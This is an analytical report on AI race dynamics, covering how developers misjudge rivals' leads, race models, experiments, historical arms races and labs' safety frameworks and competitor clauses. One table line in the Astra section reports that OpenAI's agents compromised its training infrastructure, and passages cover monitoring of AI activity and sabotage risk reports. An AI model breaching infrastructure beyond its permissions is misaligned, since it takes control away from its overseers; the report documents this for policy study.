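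The model also assumes that a hidden capability produces neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. Real developers use their internal AI systems to do research, so a hidden lead could grow faster than it does in the model, and some of the danger may come before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal progress.

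But seeing a rival sooner does not always help. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops can't start again, and that each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. In their example, when news of a stop takes two periods on average to reach the rival, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop. If both put that chance below about 9%, they race until disaster strikes. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop together or race until disaster. Above 17%, racing until disaster is no longer an equilibrium.

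Suppose each firm puts this chance at about 8%. If news takes more than 2.3 periods on average to arrive, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If it arrives a little faster, each firm prefers to keep going and wait for proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement collapses. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56 periods. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where trust is very low.

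### What if the estimate of the lead is wrong?

The firms in these models may know little, but they reason correctly from what they know. A team that knows it is ignorant also differs from a developer that is confident about a wrong date.

Suppose Lab A is four months ahead of Lab B but believes it is only two months ahead, so G is −2. Lab A has a model that needs three months of safety work before release, but it stops the work after two months because it expects Lab B to release a similar model then. It leaves a third of the safety work undone, although it could have finished with a month to spare. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that races in general leave less time for safety research at every level of capability.

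The table assumes that Lab A always works on safety for three months or for as long as it thinks its lead will last, whichever is shorter.

| True lead | Believed lead | G | Safety work done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | −2 | 2 of 3 months | Lab A releases two months before Lab B, with work missing |
| 4 months | 4 months | 0 | 3 of 3 months | Lab A releases one month before Lab B, with the work finished |
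| 2 months | 2 months | 0 | 2 of 3 months | Both release together, and Lab A has work missing |
| 2 months | 4 months | +2 | 3 of 3 months | Lab B releases one month before Lab A |

If safety work takes three months, misjudging a lead doesn't affect that work as long as the true lead and the believed lead are both longer than three months. A lab that is eight months ahead but thinks it is five months ahead still finishes the work. Misjudgment is most dangerous when the lead is about as long as the work, and the shortest measured leads over open-weight models are only about three months.

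Errors in judging a rival's progress can reduce safety work even if they average out to zero. For example, Lab A might need three months for safety work and be four months ahead, but be equally likely to believe its lead is two months or six. It does two months of work if it believes the lead is two months, and three if it believes the lead is six, which is no more than it would do with an accurate estimate. On average, it does two and a half months.

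The last row of the table is harder to judge. Lab A finished its safety work because it overestimated its lead, but Lab B's model came out first. If Lab B was just as careful, Lab A lost a month of sales and nobody was endangered. If Lab B skipped its safety work, Lab A's error let the more dangerous model come out first.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, misjudging a lead in either direction can raise the risk of disaster. If a four-month lead counts as 0.4 in their units and enmity is set to 1, a leader that knows its lead chooses a care level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. If it believes its lead is only 0.2, it lowers its care to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. If it believes its lead is 0.6, it raises its care to 0.6 and its score drops below that of a rival that takes no care. The trailing team does take no care in the model when enmity is this high, so it wins and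 disaster is certain. Overrating the lead is the worse error in this example, but only because the rival is reckless.

Followers can make dangerous errors as well. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. By that logic, a follower that wrongly believes it has caught up would deploy too soon. If followers believe their own flattering public claims, this error may matter as much as a leader's fear.

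### How do people behave when a rival is close?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

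The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The prize gave players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also plays Safe ties and gets 50 units of prize money. A player who instead chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds wins 100 units, with at most a 10% chance of losing them, even when the maximum risk is 90%. Participants chose Unsafe often in all three conditions.

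Both hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed. Participants played Unsafe no less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, did not predict their play. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

People responded most clearly to what their rival had just done. When the two were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had chosen Safe. Falling behind had a weaker effect. After both had played Safe, each step a player was behind went with odds of choosing Unsafe that were about a third higher. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round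 choices.

The paper's title is therefore stronger than the evidence for it. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is even in the opposite direction, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. These patterns turned up in a search after the main hypotheses had failed, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

Nobody in the experiment could misjudge a rival's position, because players saw each other's true position and choices in every round. A follow-up could show some players a rival who appears two steps further ahead than he is. If those players chose Unsafe more often than players who saw the rival's true position, that would be direct evidence that overrating a rival makes people less careful.

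*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, involves more realistic decisions but gives weaker evidence. Teams play the US and Chinese governments and technology companies from both countries. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. At least 39 included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance.

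No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI in the game because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. When all research was public, the companies almost always began to race, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that openness can be dangerous. But secrecy didn't lead to restraint either. Teams often spied on each other and secretly broke promises, and they often defected in the few games where they agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

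Gruetzemacher and colleagues based these findings on the recollections of three facilitators who had helped design the game, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also gave teams conditions for winning, and players faced no consequences after the last turn, so real executives might be more cautious.

### What happened when people feared a rival who was behind?

In the best-known case, fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American project, but Germany never came close to building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who had urged the US to act, saying he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. They also say uncertainty about German progress led the project to put speed ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this to be very unlikely,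 but he and his colleagues remained worried until the first test.

Fear of Germany can't fully explain that test, though, because it took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The mistaken belief helped start the project, but by then the project no longer depended on it.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s followed a similar course. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. In 1961, the US learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union exaggerated to make the US give up the race, but that the boast had the opposite effect because nobody could check it. A developer that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could provoke its rivals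 in the same way.

But this correction didn't end the race either. The US had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, about 25 times as many as when it discovered that it was ahead. Misjudging the Soviet Union may have started the buildup, but other motives must have kept it going. Both cases show that such errors can happen, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate their model, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen.

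A rival's release can also change a developer's priorities within days. In early December 2025, according to press reports of an internal memo, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google released its strong Gemini 3 model. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other work, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. This episode isn't evidence of misjudgment, because Gemini 3 was public and OpenAI could test it. The postponements also don't show whether OpenAI cut any safety work.

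*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) notes that OpenAI started its effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. A developer that reacts this fast to rumors will sometimes speed up because of a false one. In this case, a false rumor would have done little harm, since the effort was a piece of mathematics.

Ding mainly worries that a developer can speed up its rivals by acting responsibly. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, it also revealed that it had a model able to find them. In Ding's model, a rival speeds up only if it thinks the developer giving the warning is probably advanced. Advanced developers have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they give fewer warnings, and the rival takes this into account.

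Suppose that 60% of developers with a dangerous finding are advanced, and that the rival speeds up if it thinks the chance that a developer is advanced is above 50%. A speed-up lowers an advanced developer's payoff by 2 units and a less advanced one's by 1, while giving a warning raises either developer's payoff by 1. By Ding's formula, the rival speeds up after a quarter of warnings. If a subsidy doubles the value of a warning, developers warn more often, but the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. The rival in this model is right about the odds on average, but it still sometimes speeds up in response to a developer that isn't ahead.

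The opposite error, underrating a rival, can allow a competitor to be more cautious. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and other countries didn't race to respond because they didn't realize how advanced its program was. But this caution may end once the rival's progress becomes clear. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the US had underestimated Soviet progress and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the launch, he made the American satellite program urgent. One launch attempt failed that December, and the US put a satellite into orbit in January 1958.

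The US rocket program spent the slow years before Sputnik struggling with delays, and they did not give it a more reliable rocket. A developer that believes it is far ahead gains time, but its models become safer only if it uses that time to work on safety.

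## What happens to safety promises that rest on these forecasts?

Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards they will apply as their models grow more dangerous. Safeguards can take months to build, so a developer has to forecast its own progress to have them ready in time. Some frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which makes a duty depend on what rivals do or how advanced they are. Expecting its own models to become dangerous sooner than they do can be expensive for a developer, but it is usually safer than expecting the danger too late. Under most competitor clauses, overrating a rival is more dangerous than underrating one, because the developer may conclude that its duty doesn't apply.

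The evidence on safeguards comes from comparing promises with outcomes. Competitor clauses make developers compare themselves with rivals, but no developer seems to have published the forecasts it would use, so the only way to judge these clauses is to examine their wording.

### Having safeguards ready in time

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Suppose Lab A expects a model to cross a threshold in month 12 and plans to finish the safeguards in the same month. The time it spends with a dangerous model and no safeguards is

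gap = actual safeguards date − actual crossing date = e(capability) − e(safeguards)

where each e is a forecast error. If the capability arrives in month 9 and the safeguards in month 12, the gap is 3 months, and Lab A must either stop work on the model or carry on without protection. If both arrive in month 15, there is no gap. If the capability arrives in month 15 and the safeguards in month 12, Lab A has paid for three months of safeguards it didn't need.

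Optimism about capabilities is therefore fairly harmless here, provided the developer isn't even more optimistic about its safeguards. Problems arise when a developer underestimates how fast AI is improving, as most forecasters recently have, or underestimates how long its own safety work will take (the planning fallacy).

Anthropic has avoided the planning fallacy at least once. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. Its target date was 1 January 2027, which it gave with "moderate confidence". *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, 87 days early. This is only one goal, and Anthropic graded itself. But the company met the goal by building an automated system, which suggests that faster AI progress can make safeguards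 arrive sooner, as well as dangers.

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, which shows how a developer can manage without an exact forecast. The company had described its plans for them the previous October, according to Anthropic (2026), so it had at least seven months to prepare. Such precautions also have drawbacks. When OpenAI later added safeguards to one of its models, it warned that the extra checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. People may also stop believing a developer that raises too many false alarms.

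The first version of Anthropic's framework called for a sixfold buffer, so a model should be far enough below a threshold that six times as much effective computing power wouldn't take it across. After a year, Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions" and dropped the figure. By February 2026, it was also finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. It decided to publish a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

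### Astra reaches the threshold before the new rules

OpenAI had less warning. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, the higher of which is "Critical". A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

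That expectation was a forecast, and it seems to have been wrong. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming Astra model was Critical. It had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. On 18 August, it was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

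| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down the service that ran code during training, after finding that its agents had compromised its infrastructure |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused internal work with it that didn't meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Judged Astra to be Critical and its safeguards to be sufficient |
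| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* are the sources for the last steps. The release came only 27 days after the first warning.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the promise took effect. The framework requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, and OpenAI added them. But some Astra training continued under these stricter controls, and a critic could argue that a model that might already be Critical should have triggered the halt. OpenAI would presumably answer that it had specified the controls by the time it classified the model.

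The restrictions slowed OpenAI down and used computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the AI activity it watched. But the restrictions hardly reduced total training. In the week after 7 August, the share of GPUs working on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number working on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that the other models were already using almost three times as many GPUs as the Astra-class models, and that the total fell by only about 2%. They cover only one week and one type of training. OpenAI concluded that researchers had probably moved some work to models without the restrictions.

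A safety promise about one model can delay that model without slowing the company much. A rival that took the Astra announcement to mean OpenAI had stopped would have overestimated its own lead.

### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has moved furthest towards depending on rivals. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 2, from October 2024, made the tests more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

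That commitment had exceptions, although Anthropic now describes it as applying regardless of what other developers did. Version 1 allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent catastrophe. A footnote in version 2 let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent protection, or was about to. A forecast about a rival could therefore already weaken the commitment in 2024.

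Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, replaced the general pledge. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do but that Anthropic won't promise to do alone. An appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", sets out three situations in which Anthropic accepts further duties. The table gives the conditions in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

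| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models, and delay until it can |
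| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own and that it could do the same at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The two duties to delay apply only to highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. It also counts if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at least twice as fast as both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. For this second test, it must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the speed-up and that progress will accelerate further.

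By this definition, Anthropic is close to the threshold. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at just below 2, and the confidence interval extends above 2. METR's measure isn't identical to the one in the policy, but if it is a reasonable guide, we can't tell from the best available evidence whether either duty to delay could apply yet. A company that slightly underestimates its own progress would conclude that neither does.

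Anthropic revised this threshold in both April and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". After the July revision, the threshold isn't crossed if AI is speeding up research a lot but other factors are slowing it down by as much. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it also means a developer can have AI doing much of its research and still have no obligations under the two clauses.

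### Who decides that Anthropic is ahead?

Anthropic doesn't define "soon", "clear evidence" or "significant lead". Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decisions on risk. The officer also interprets the policy where it is unclear. The company concedes that it often won't have enough information about competitors to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment.

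If Anthropic defends a decision largely on the ground that rivals' models create the same risks anyway, the decision needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the board's members. Anthropic must also set out in its risk report what it knows about how its current and future models compare with competitors'. Once it has a highly capable model, and if it heavily redacts the public report, at least one outside reviewer without a financial interest in the company must see a nearly complete version. Anthropic will ask for the reviewer's public comments within 30 days. The reviewer sees Anthropic's evidence about its rivals but not the rivals' unreleased models.

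If a developer must delay only when it has clear evidence of a lead, knowing less about its rivals can free it from that duty. Suppose Anthropic has just built a highly capable model and expects its closest rival to need another eight months. Suppose also that it treats "clear evidence" as 90% confidence that no rival will have such a model within six months. If its estimate has a standard deviation of four months, it can be only 69% confident that the rival needs more than six, so the duty to delay doesn't apply. If better information cuts the standard deviation to a month and a half, its confidence rises to 91% and the duty applies, even though its best guess is still eight months.

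The clause also covers every competitor. If three rivals are equally distant and progress independently, there is only a 75% chance that all three need more than six months, even with the better information. Anthropic could be well ahead of each of them and still not have to delay. Since developers know little about each other's internal models, the duty to delay may rarely apply.

### Clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

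OpenAI's competitor clause, by contrast, starts with a duty to apply its safeguards, which OpenAI may weaken if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones (High is the level below Critical). In April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. But to weaken its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. It must also share information to support its claim that it is more protective. An internal safety group advises, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

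OpenAI's clause requires a confirmed event, so a forecast that a rival will soon cross a threshold doesn't satisfy it. This makes the clause less vulnerable to bad forecasts than Anthropic's clauses. But the event may be the development of an unreleased model, which OpenAI could hardly confirm without the rival's help.

An older promise has a trigger that is purely a forecast. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before it did. The Charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI would have to estimate when its rival would succeed and whether OpenAI itself would succeed sooner. It would also have to admit that the rival was trustworthy.

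Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the vaguest about how its commitments depend on rivals. In the 2025 versions, the company noted that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It therefore has to judge its rivals' caution more than their speed.

### What happens when the estimate is wrong

| Clause | If the developer overrates its own lead | If the developer overrates a rival's progress |
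|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It keeps delaying after a rival has caught up | It doesn't delay, although it has time to |
| Competitors are careful | It may leave out a careless rival that is about to arrive, and accept a duty that doesn't apply | It may count a careless rival that is far behind, and reject a duty that does apply |
| OpenAI may weaken safeguards | It keeps strong safeguards when it could weaken them | It may weaken safeguards without good reason, unless its checks reveal the mistake |
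| OpenAI's Charter | It keeps racing against a project that will finish first | It gives up a race that it might have won |

In the first three rows, overrating a rival weakens safety, because the clauses would allow a leader to cut its safety work short out of fear without breaking its promises. Under the Charter, however, a developer that overrates a careful rival stops racing sooner.

The duty in Anthropic's first clause ends when Anthropic "no longer" believes it has a significant lead, even if it still has one. Suppose it is four months ahead and needs three months to contain the risk, but after one month rumors convince it that a rival is about to catch up. It could resume at once with two months of the work undone.

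Nobody knows which mistake Anthropic is more likely to make. The clearest cases of people overrating a rival are private messages that argued for a change of course, and someone at Anthropic who wanted to end a delay would be in much the same position. But the company's public statements could make the clause harder to escape, because if it tells investors that it is far ahead, it can't easily tell an outside reviewer that it has no clear evidence of a lead.

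Developers can also misjudge how careful their rivals are. Suppose Labs A and B both have safeguards that score 80 out of 100, and each is allowed to lower its score to 5 points above the other's. Suppose also that each underestimates the other's score by 20 points. Lab A thinks Lab B is at 60 and drops to 65. Lab B then thinks Lab A is at 45 and drops to 50. Both believe they are the more careful lab at every step. If each knew the other's true score, neither could lower its safeguards. OpenAI's promise to share information when it weakens its safeguards would help stop this decline, provided the rival responded with its own accurate information.

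### Should a promise depend on rivals at all?

Anthropic's main argument for competitor clauses is that the danger comes from the whole industry. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. A promise the company would have to break under pressure isn't worth much, but a conditional promise might survive.

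The clause about careful competitors could also spare companies from having to go first without knowing whether the rest would follow. If every leading developer adopted it and could see that the others had strong safeguards, each would be bound to keep its own.

One objection is that developers may all wait for each other, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes in its title. One careless developer ends the duty for everyone else, and when the race is close, Anthropic's duty as a leader doesn't apply either. The two clauses therefore require no delay in the most worrying case, a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic replies that its ordinary plans still apply and that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, which is a weaker commitment than the one it made in 2023.

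Anthropic also gave up the older pledge before it needed to. Its new policy said that the situation it feared, having to stop while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore dropped the pledge because of a forecast about rivals rather than anything they had done. Changing a promise in advance is more honest than breaking it in a crisis, but a narrower exception, like OpenAI's requirement of a confirmed event, would have prepared for the same crisis while weakening the promise less.

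Frameworks have been a poor guide to which companies slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI held back Astra, while Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. The positions changed again on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

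A company can continue development while it pauses releases. A pause could even make forecasts about Anthropic worse, because rivals who judge the company by its released models will be looking at older and older ones. The loss curves Kaplan published four days later partly made up for this.

### Calls to slow down together

If no developer wants to slow down alone, a government could help them do it together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, but didn't ask for an immediate one (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The statement called for an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex,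 *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which had 1,224 signatures by Mowshowitz's count (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The signatories gave uncertainty as a reason, writing that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress. That is a good reason to build the tools early, since people can start work without forecasting the right moment to use them.

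Amodei followed with his own call in September, proposing that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the US seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators at AI companies. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and to control the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

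Critics doubt the motives behind such proposals. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting the companies already there. A general slowdown does benefit the leading company if it keeps its lead. But Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with Amodei within hours, and they can't all expect to gain from preserving the current ranking unless each believes his company is ahead. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that tech companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for mandatory outside audits.

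The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made the best-known objection to slowing down. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said in September, according to Axios, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This is also a forecast about a rival. He may well be right that China wouldn't pause, but a short delay would let China take the lead only if it were close enough behind, and the measured gaps range from about three to eight months. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, so a delay of that length would be shorter than any of those gaps.

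The objection is more convincing for long delays, and for races between American companies, where leads are often shorter. A one-month delay may be enough for OpenAI to fall behind Anthropic. That risk is a reason for a common rule, which the signatories of the July statement wanted governments to make possible.

### Could outsiders judge the race better?

Outside evaluators with access to a developer's internal evidence can correct its view of itself. METR was able to use evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published assessment, so a law or an agreement could rely on the evaluator's conclusion without making every detail public. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar access across the industry. Industry-wide access matters for competitor clauses because an evaluator who sees only one company's evidence can't tell how far ahead that company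 is.

Disclosure by the developers is easier to arrange. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Fortune called OpenAI's September figures "unusually granular". But OpenAI measures how long its agents run, while Anthropic counts lines of merged code, so nobody can use the two measures to calculate one company's lead in months. Disclosure would improve forecasts about rivals much more if the companies ran the same tests on their best internal models and reported the results on the same dates.

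More openness could also make a close race more dangerous, as some of the models in the previous section predict. An evaluator with access to several developers could avoid part of this problem by answering one question for each clause. For Anthropic's duty as a leader, that question would be whether any rival is likely to have a highly capable model within, say, six months. If the answer were no, Anthropic would have to finish its safety work, and it would not see its rivals' scores. If the answer were yes, Anthropic would learn that the race is close and might be tempted to hurry, so the answer should come with a rule that binds both companies. The evaluator could still be wrong, but it would have seen both sides' internal models and would have no product to sell.

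This would require rivals to trust the same evaluator with their most valuable secrets, and no company can arrange it alone. In the meantime, a developer could improve its own clause with little effort. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each one, it could forecast, with probabilities, when it and each of three main rivals will cross the threshold for highly capable models. If publishing the dates would help competitors, it could give the unredacted versions to an outside reviewer. Forecasts of a single threshold would allow only three comparisons per report between Anthropic's forecast for itself and its forecast for a rival, all depending on the same few arrival dates. Adding nearer milestones, such as fixed scores on shared tests, would produce results within months and let the reviewer see whether Anthropic tends to overrate itself or its rivals before a promise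 depends on the answer.
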